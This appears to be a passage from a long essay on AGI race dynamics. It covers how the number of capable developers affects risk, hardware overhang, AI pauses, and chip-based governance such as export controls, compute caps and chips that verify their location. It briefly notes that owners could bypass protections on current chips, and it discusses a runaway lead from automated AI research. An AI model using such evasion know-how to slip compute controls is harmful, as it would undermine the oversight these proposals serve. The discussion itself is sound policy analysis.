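Gan took the 75% for three labs from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the pattern in the table is more reliable than the percentages. Most of the damage comes from replacing one common rule with two independent labs. A fifth lab makes no difference, because four labs already put everything except a fixed safety budget into research. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five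 labs.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also conclude that firms shift resources from safety to speed as their number grows. They identify a critical number of firms above which each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

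In the model, cheaper compute always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. Below it, the extra resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. The same resources make AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the threshold. So lower compute costs help new firms enter and may also make the resulting crowded market riskier.

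The number of parties may not matter if each can immediately see when another stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good at any time. Beyond a certain point, a firm wants to stop if its rival does. If each sees the other stop immediately, both stop by that point, because each knows that the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, until only one is left, and that firm prefers to stop too.

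That chain holds only if every firm is rational and knows that the others are. If a firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. News that arrives late can have the same result. Fudenberg and Koh work out these effects for two firms, but a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless member, and the chance is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

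This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose once and can't respond, so information only shows the leader how close the next team is. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms watch each other continuously, which seems more realistic because companies can revise their plans.

### Free riders, payments and inspectors

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to do less for their common interests than small ones. Each member bears the full burden of its contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit. It therefore does better to let the others contribute, and in a large group the others may not notice.

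A small example shows how this limits treaties. Suppose restraint costs a party 10 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 3. Three parties that restrain themselves receive 9 each and lose money, while four receive 12 and gain 2 each. In a world of four parties, an agreement can hold, because if one leaves, the other three will stop too and the one that left will get nothing. With 20 parties, each gains 50 if all restrain themselves. If one leaves, the other 19 still gain 47 each by continuing, so they continue and the one that left gets 57. Every party therefore wants to be the one outside, and the agreement tends to shrink until it has four members.

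Barrett (1999) proved a general version of Olson's claim that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when nobody can force them to. The limit depends on the problem and can be lower than three countries or as high as 200. Agreements among about 200 countries hold only if the gains from cooperating are small enough that one member's departure makes the whole effort pointless for the rest. Barrett (1994) had reached a similarly gloomy result for environmental treaties among many countries.

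Restraint is difficult partly because the members of an agreement can't easily punish outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a subgroup may gain from acting alone, so it would also hurt itself if it stopped contributing in order to punish the free riders.

Greenhouse gas negotiations can partly avoid this problem by involving fewer parties. The VoxEU column *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the 20 or so largest emitters, which works because the small ones add little to the warming. The same approach would work for AI if the damage grew with the size of the project, but not if one small laboratory's system could be catastrophic.

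A company can free ride on others' restraint only if it survives the consequences of not holding back itself. Two readers of Bergal's post disagreed about whether it would. One expected each deployed system to do a small harm spread over all of society, so the firm that deployed it would gain more than it lost. The other replied that if the total harm is large enough, "your share of it is still death". If the second reader is right and everyone knows it, nobody has a reason to free ride, and the remaining danger comes from mistakes and mistrust. If builders wrongly believe the first reader, they will free ride anyway.

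Payments can persuade reluctant parties to join an agreement. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, signed in 1911, as a successful agreement with just four members. The countries with seal colonies gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins, and in return those two stopped hunting seals at sea. But as the number of parties grows, there is less money for each. An agreement that produces $100 billion of benefits can pay five reluctant parties up to $20 billion each, but 100 parties only up to $1 billion each. If every party must sign, the last one to do so can also demand the most. And paying parties that could build AGI gives others a reason to develop the ability to build it.

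The work of checking grows faster than the group. If every party watches every other, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five parties form 10 pairs, 11 form 55 and 100 form 4,950. A shared inspectorate needs only one relationship with each party, rather than one for each pair, but all of them have to trust it with their secrets. The inspectorate also has to know who the parties are, and a small team that rents its chips might be able to hide in a way that a company with a gigawatt data center can't.

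The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that large groups do have one advantage over small ones. They have more resources and more people who might contribute, which is why they have produced larger social movements. A demonstration succeeds if enough people come, no matter how many stay home. Restraint on AGI may need every party to take part, but enforcing it doesn't, and a larger group has more members who could pay for enforcement.

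### Would fewer parties be safer?

A few powerful parties can sometimes stop everyone else. If two governments controlled most of the world's compute and agreed on restraint, the number of smaller parties would matter much less, because the two could threaten each of them with sanctions or force. The number of parties in the formula would then be closer to two, plus any able to hide. But this depends on the two governments agreeing, and they may be rivals.

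Two rivals can race very hard. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them held by the United States and the Soviet Union. In Gan's model, two labs already lose most of the safety that a common rule would give them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a party that has invested more in safety has an additional reason to reach AGI before a careless rival. This can happen with only two parties if each is convinced that the other is the careless one.

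A small number of parties can also avoid a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The paper compares two possible equilibria, racing and mutual restraint. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and both are when the risk is middling. When the risk is high, only restraint is, because each firm has too much to lose. Hidden progress weakens restraint, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise uses a model of two countries to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. One of the main quantities in that model is how much the loser of a safe race suffers. These results suggest that going from 20 parties to two helps less than persuading the two that the danger is real and letting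 them see each other's work.

It also matters who the extra party is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed can sometimes improve the outcome, because private competitors respond by becoming more careful. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms hold back to learn from a rival's early deployment. But a rush to deploy too early becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, and frontier models are built in quite similar ways.

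Gan's most surprising result is that labs in the model would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Real releases are late and incomplete, so some of the race would remain. They would also give the findings to parties outside the model and so spread the ability to build AGI, which is the same danger that falling costs create.

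The strongest reason to be wary of having few AGI builders is the risk of concentrated power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break down. Having only one or two builders favors both restraint and this kind of concentration. Someone who fears a permanent oligarchy more than an accident could reasonably accept more builders, though models of racing suggest that this would greatly reduce safety.

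### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. By that month, four countries had tested a nuclear bomb. Today nine have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The forecast failed even though nuclear weapons became easier to build. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make them. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to do it. Sweden ran a serious program and abandoned it in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

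Enriching uranium also got cheaper. A gas centrifuge uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion method needs for the same amount of enrichment, and a centrifuge plant is much easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, while Libya gave up its program in 2003. So falling costs and stolen designs did increase the number of nuclear-armed countries, but far fewer countries built weapons than could have.

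Most states that could build a bomb chose not to, for reasons that included alliances, inspections, domestic opposition and fear of sanctions or attack. This is good evidence that parties able to build something won't necessarily build it, but much weaker evidence that an agreement can work if a single violation would defeat it. Six countries, counting South Africa, acquired nuclear weapons after Kennedy spoke, and the world survived because one more nuclear state is not in itself a catastrophe.

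These figures give a crude value for *p*. If 25 to 40 states without the bomb were able to build it in an average year, then about 0.2–0.4% of them did so each year. At 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 11 AI developers goes ahead within ten years would be 28%. The true figure for AI is probably higher, because an AI developer, unlike a government building a bomb, earns more from customers with each step towards the dangerous system. The developer also may not know which step will produce it.

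### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 looks like a counterexample to most of the theory. Every member of the United Nations has ratified this treaty, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the gains were substantial. At the start, though, the negotiators had to deal with relatively few chemical companies, which made nearly all of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont alone made about a quarter.

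The treaty also changed the incentives that keep large groups from cooperating. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. DuPont and its competitors could sell substitutes at a price most users accepted, so they could stop making the old chemicals and stay in business.

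Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 another team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Monitoring caught the cheating, but it took years. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay because the damage depends on the total amount released.

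Any competent chemical company can still make CFCs, but hardly any want to, so *p* is close to zero for nearly all of them and their number barely matters. A substitute with the same effect on AI would have to give developers most of what they hope to earn from AGI without the dangerous abilities. That is hard to imagine, because customers want many of those abilities.

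## What would a hardware overhang change?

An agreement on restraint has a better chance if its members can spot newcomers early. Usually they can, because a company that will be able to build a dangerous system in three years is probably already hiring researchers and ordering chips. A hardware overhang could remove that warning. Far more compute would already exist than the system needs, so many parties could build it at the same time once they had the missing software or permission.

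People use the term for several different situations. *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author asked some friends to define it and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author finds this definition useless, since very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. A reader suggested a better test, which asks whether one or a few insights that researchers could easily find would let someone build AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs use.

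### Chips that arrive before the software

The oldest meaning of "hardware overhang" dates from when nobody knew how to build AGI at any price. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than human speed by the time somebody writes the software. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Bostrom wrote of a "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

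Shulman and Sandberg explain why the timing of AGI matters in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), and Sandberg summarizes the argument in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears when the richest project can just afford to run it. That leaves little spare capacity for more copies, so further growth has to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, chips keep improving for years beyond what human-level AI needs. Whoever finds the missing idea can then run many copies, or a much faster version, right away, so the arrival of AGI is likely to be sudden if it comes late.

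Sandberg's evidence was that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, and that if 1,000 researchers needed ten years to find them, 10,000 probably couldn't do it in one. That picture fits 2010 better than 2026. Developers have since put new compute to work about as fast as they could pay for it, and their models have improved. Some important ideas may still be missing, but the field no longer has plenty of hardware and little software worth running on it.

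### Compute that developers could buy but haven't

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures an overhang by how much larger a leading lab could quickly make its training runs if it wanted to and the rules allowed it. A rich company could therefore cause a jump just by deciding to spend more. Companies seemed to have a lot of room to do this in 2023, when GPT-4 had reportedly cost up to $100 million and the largest technology companies were worth more than $1 trillion each.

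But turning money into compute takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will wait to see how each product sells before they pay for the next increase in scale. It also estimates that every tenfold increase significantly lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Even without these delays, unspent money would do little for newcomers, because most of it belongs to the companies that are already ahead.

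### One training run, very many copies

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that finishes a training run can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and could run on about eight. The reader added that the gap widens with scale, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

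Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025 could have run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at a total of 20 billion tokens a second on fairly short requests, or 500 million on requests that each came with 128,000 tokens to read first. The estimate assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 100,000 of these chips could run about 17 million copies of the model on short requests or 420,000 on long ones. An AGI would probably work on long tasks and might be a much larger model, but even a tenth of the lower figure is several times the staff of any AI company.

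Cheap copies also affect who has access to a capability. According to a comment published by AI Impacts, a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights being able to run many copies. Cheap copies also weaken one of the more reassuring ideas in the discussion of Bergal's post, that a million lesser systems would together outweigh the best one. The reader who proposed this conceded that it can fail if deployment is very cheap, because there would then be many copies of the best system, and it would matter a lot who controlled them.

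### How large was the overhang in chess?

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, posted by the LessWrong user hippke in August 2020, examined how little hardware a modern program would have needed to do the same. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played slower versions of itself and older programs. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which processors would have been that slow.

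Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second). A 486 desktop processor from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary computer sold three years before Deep Blue's victory could have played at the champion's level if the software had existed. At its largest, the overhang equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

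hippke put the error in the compute estimates at perhaps 20%, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. The test's other limits are more serious. It kept the amount of memory constant, although very old machines had much less. The overhang also shrinks on computers from the 1980s, which are too slow to play well with any program. And programs based on neural networks, the kind most like modern AI, coped worse with slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and some old machines might not be able to run it at all.

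In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. The first measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one on old hardware, and the second measures how much the old program needs to beat the new one on new hardware. The results can differ greatly, by a factor of 100 in his made-up example, because programmers spend part of their effort on making good use of bigger machines. hippke's version is the relevant one for an overhang because it tests what existing hardware could do with better software.

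Large gains from software are common outside chess. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

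Programmers took two decades to close the chess overhang. They improved Stockfish partly by testing small changes in enormous numbers of games, on machines far faster than a 486. Even a very large overhang can therefore shrink gradually. A sudden jump requires most of the gain to come from one missing idea, or from a rule that ends on a particular day.

### Thirty-seven parties or five hundred

A toy model shows why a jump would be so hard on an agreement. Suppose that five parties can afford a dangerous system that costs $1 billion, and that the number able to pay a given sum rises in inverse proportion to it. If the system costs *c* dollars, the number of capable parties is

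$$N(c) = 5\times\frac{10^9}{c}$$

In the model, money is the only obstacle and everyone learns of a better method immediately. Chip performance per dollar is assumed to grow by a factor of 1.49 each year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, and methods stay the same unless a breakthrough cuts the compute needed a hundredfold.

| | Cost of the system | Capable parties |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 5 |
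| After one year of cheaper chips | $670 million | 7 |
| After three years | $300 million | 17 |
| After five years | $140 million | 37 |
| Immediately after the breakthrough | $10 million | 500 |

If negotiators can bring ten newcomers a year into an agreement, they keep up with gradual growth for four years, and only about two parties are still outside at the end of the fifth. After the breakthrough, they face 495 newcomers at once and need almost 50 years to bring them all in. If every party has an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 31% with 37 parties and over 99% with 500.

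The result depends heavily on how money is distributed. If the number of parties rises only with the square root of the fall in cost, there are 14 after five years and 50 after the breakthrough. Thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals have $10 million, but most couldn't recruit a team able to use the new method, so the actual number would depend on how hard the breakthrough was to apply.

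Ordinary progress would eventually cut the cost a hundredfold too. Cheaper chips alone would take 11 or 12 years to do it, but if methods also improve threefold a year, it would take just over three. An overhang removes those three years, during which governments could write rules and leading developers could prepare defenses.

A hundredfold breakthrough would be slightly larger than any known one. The switch to the Transformer was worth an estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 compute budgets. One reader of Bergal's post expected the cost of running new algorithms to fall very quickly, often within a year, because at first nobody has worked out the shortcuts or adapted the code to run well on GPUs. A second fall in cost might therefore soon follow the first.

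### If the new method stays secret

If the discoverer keeps the breakthrough secret, the other four parties still need $1 billion, so the number of capable parties stays at five and there is no access effect. But the discoverer's $1 billion now buys what $100 billion would have bought before, so the discoverer alone gets the performance effect.

This is much better for restraint if the discoverer is careful, because one decision to hold back is enough for as long as the secret lasts. It may not last long, because engineers who change jobs can take a method with them. Everyone else would also know there was something to look for if one company's products suddenly improved by a large amount. Asking the others not to use the method would raise Szilard's problem, since explaining the request would reveal part of the method.

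### Would later parties still matter?

Some people think an overhang would help the first mover so much that the number of parties would stop mattering. The first company with the right software could run a vast number of AIs at once and set them to work on better software. By the time anyone else matched the original software, the leader would be too far ahead to catch.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a modern version of this. AI that can do AI research finds better architectures, training methods and data, and the improved AI finds more. These gains come from chips that already exist, so they don't have to wait for new factories.

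The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Economists often describe two inputs that can only partly replace each other with a formula like this one, which gives both inputs equal weight:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labor and *K* is compute, and all three start at 1. When *ρ* is below zero, more labor helps less and less if compute stays fixed. Even with unlimited labor, the pace can't exceed

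$$Y_{\max}=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If *ρ* is −0.2, the limit is 32, close to the roughly 30-fold ceiling that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives for the same value. If *ρ* is −1, the limit is only 2.

If automated research sped up software progress 30-fold, a developer with a four-month lead would make ten years' worth of progress before its rivals reached the point where it started. If it only doubled the pace, the leader would make eight months' worth, and its rivals could still compete. The claim about first movers therefore depends mostly on how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow automated research, which nobody has measured well.

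Later parties can still do harm even if the leader is far ahead, unless the leader stops them or protects everyone else from what they build. The prospect of such a lead also makes a race more likely. Sandberg thought a sudden breakthrough would leave little time to make the AIs docile and would tempt developers to compromise on safety, because being first would be worth so much.

### Would a pause make the jump worse?

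In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was safer to build AGI early. He thought short timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang. AI would then probably improve more slowly once AGI existed, which would give society more time to adapt.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose used this to argue against pausing. She expected a realistic pause to cover software but not chip development, because chips have so many other uses. If price-performance kept doubling every two and a half years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Existing models would improve during the pause, since cheaper computing lets them try more ideas before answering. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models.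 Ending the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett similarly warned that capabilities could jump almost overnight once a pause ended, with longer pauses leading to larger jumps.

AI Impacts replied that such a leap needs two things to happen. The pause has to end suddenly, and developers have to catch up quickly with where they would have been. A little algebra makes the second condition clearer. If a pause lasts *T* years and developers then quickly recover a share *κ* of the lost progress,

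$$\text{sudden progress}=\kappa T,\qquad \text{lasting delay}=(1-\kappa)T$$

If *κ* = 1, a three-year pause gains no time and ends with three years of progress at once. If *κ* = 1/3, it gains two years and ends with one year of progress at once.

There are good reasons to expect *κ* to be well below 1. Developers learn from each run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if they did one of 10^27 the year before. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that without revenue from new models, companies would invest less in chip design, factories and research. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so it might take almost as long after the pause as it would have before. By this account, a pause reduces the time safety researchers have with powerful models only if developers use up the overhang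 within months.

A reader of that post disagreed, arguing that if Nvidia released three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as fast as the last, $1 billion would buy about 64 times as much compute at the end. That estimate seems far too high. New generations of Nvidia's consumer chips, the reader's example, have recently come out about every two years, and at the annual 1.49-fold rate for AI chips, a dollar would buy only 3.3 times as much compute after three years.

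AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that stalled and then jumped back to their old trend, and found no convincing case. Land speed records came closest, but the catch-up didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. Discussion of the study raised the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the navies of the other great powers didn't follow the same pattern. This is only weak evidence against a leap in AI after a pause, because it is hard to find another technology whose most important ingredient would keep improving for other customers during a pause.

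OpenAI's own expansion weakened Altman's argument. Its data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, or from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. The company expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. These chips add to the stock of hardware that a sudden improvement in software could exploit, and starting early was supposed to keep that stock small. Altman could answer that chips in constant use don't pile up, but that is true only as long as progress stays gradual.

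If a pause also limits how many chips companies can make or where they can install them, much less computing capacity builds up. AI Impacts notes that concern about overhang clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas. For a cap on training compute, it recommends raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety audits, so that the accumulated capacity doesn't all become usable at once.

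In the toy model, cheaper chips raise the number of parties able to build AGI from 5 to 17 in three years, with or without a pause on training. But after a pause, all 17 could start from nearly the same place, whereas without one, the original five would by then have better systems and perhaps better defenses. A leader that worries about losing this advantage has a reason to refuse a pause even if it expects no leap in capability when the pause ends.

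### Scarce chips in 2026

A kind of hardware overhang existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold, and that spare manufacturing capacity is now running out. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's production of ordinary computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

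By the spring of 2026, AI companies were short of compute. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several leading developers feared they hadn't bought enough. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* described Claude users who reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold, though it called these figures highly uncertain.

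So there are few idle chips, as the rise in rents also suggests. But an overhang doesn't require idle chips, because an owner can take busy ones away from customers. The Colossus 2 data center, which could repeat the largest training run on public record in about nine days, could do one 11 times as large in 100 days. Its owner would lose a lot of revenue and have to break its rental contract with Anthropic, but a company that believed it was about to build AGI might accept that.

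Chip scarcity would also do little to stop newcomers after a hundredfold breakthrough. At a recent price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, $10 million rents about 1,700 chips for three months. Together, the 500 parties in the toy model would need about 830,000 chips, roughly 5% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. Their demand would drive up rents and some would have to wait, but most could probably find the chips within a year.

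The shortage also weakens one of the best replies to the worry that a pause would create an overhang, which is that investment in chips would collapse if nobody could train larger models. That was plausible in 2023. Customers now want to use existing models more than the companies can supply, so a pause that covered only training would probably leave much of the spending in place. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest over $1 trillion in 2027. They would spend less if they expected no better models, but many of the new chips would still arrive, and developers could switch them to training on the day the pause ended.

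The jump in software might come soon. OpenAI wrote in November that 2027 could conceivably bring an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements". It based this on how suddenly its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. However, deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and its unreleased model is at 0.732. At the pace METR measured for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

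An avalanche like that would happen when millions of chips are already running, which is very close to what Shulman and Sandberg described. At first it would probably benefit only the company that caused it, because leading developers no longer publish their best methods. But if an AI can find those methods, a rival with an equally good AI may find them too. The secret might then last only as long as the leader's advantage in models, which has recently been measured in months.

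## Could limits on chips keep the number small?

Most plans for keeping the number of parties able to build AGI small start with hardware, because very few factories can make the chips that leading AI developers use. Training methods are harder to control, since a single engineer who leaves a company can take knowledge of a new method along.

ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory.

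TSMC's lead is growing. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chip, rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power shipped by the five main sellers of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

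Ownership has become more concentrated too, and cheaper compute has so far gone mostly to the companies that already had the most. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is a little uncertain because Epoch AI doesn't explicitly estimate how many chips smugglers brought into mainland China.

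Large clusters are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think anyone can find a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

### Refusing to sell

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed under the limits by passing data between chips more slowly. The government banned exports of those chips a year later, but DeepSeek had already bought the H800s it used to train DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for Chinese customers. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the policy and said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved buyers in China.

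The controls seem to have greatly reduced Chinese capacity. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, 22 times as many. American rules prevent TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy ASML's best machines. Only part of the gap comes from the controls, since Chinese AI companies earn much less and would have bought fewer chips anyway.

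SMIC is growing quickly from a low base. Its sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $3.01 billion, and its share of contract chipmaking rose from 5.1% to 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those sales were 29% above its quarterly average for 2025. SMIC also makes many older chips, so its revenue is only a rough guide to how many AI processors it can produce.

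The controls have done much less to reduce the number of capable parties. The chips that Huawei shipped in that one quarter, running at 30% of their peak speed, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two and a half months. Several Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the large American lead in compute. Export controls shrink a country's share of the world's compute, but its ability to reach a given level of danger depends on its total compute, which keeps rising.

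A common objection is that the controls push China to build its own supply chain, which would eventually remove the bottleneck. China wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy. They may have done more damage to trust. China has seen the United States use the bottleneck against it, so it has good reason to suspect a treaty that relies on the same bottleneck.

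### A ceiling that moves down

Export controls apply to some countries and leave the others free to continue. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed that governments apply limits to everyone. They would shut down the large clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, with no exception for governments or militaries. They would lower the cap as training methods improved. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out draft legal language for such a cap.

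Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is more permissive. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training, about twice what Grok 4 took, so no publicly recorded model would have exceeded it. The limit counts all the compute that went into a model, including the training of any larger model it was distilled from, which removes one of the easiest ways to get around a cap. A second limit would keep AI systems from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second.

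Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause and compulsory registration. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Countries that sign would deny high-end hardware to those that don't.

Chips would do much of the enforcing. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of the essay that explains the scheme, describes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a chip returns a signed message after *t* seconds, its distance from the sender is at most

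$$d_{\max}=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km.

Aguirre thinks current chips have the features needed for a first version. But Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass the protections on today's chips, and that secure ones will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors inside the data centers.

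### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed of these proposals is a draft by Scher and colleagues, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to prevent, for decades if necessary, artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task). The United States and China would run it through an executive council on which each would have a veto.

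| | *Keep the Future Human* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of an existing model above | counts towards the same total | 10^23 FLOP |
| Developers must report training above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Linked chips that need supervision | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s | more than 16 H100s' worth |
| Limits on AI research | no general ban | bans on work that advances general AI or helps people evade the agreement |

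The cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A run at the cap would cost about €9 million at the price and speed of EngGPT2, the small €500,000 run. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because they wanted a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

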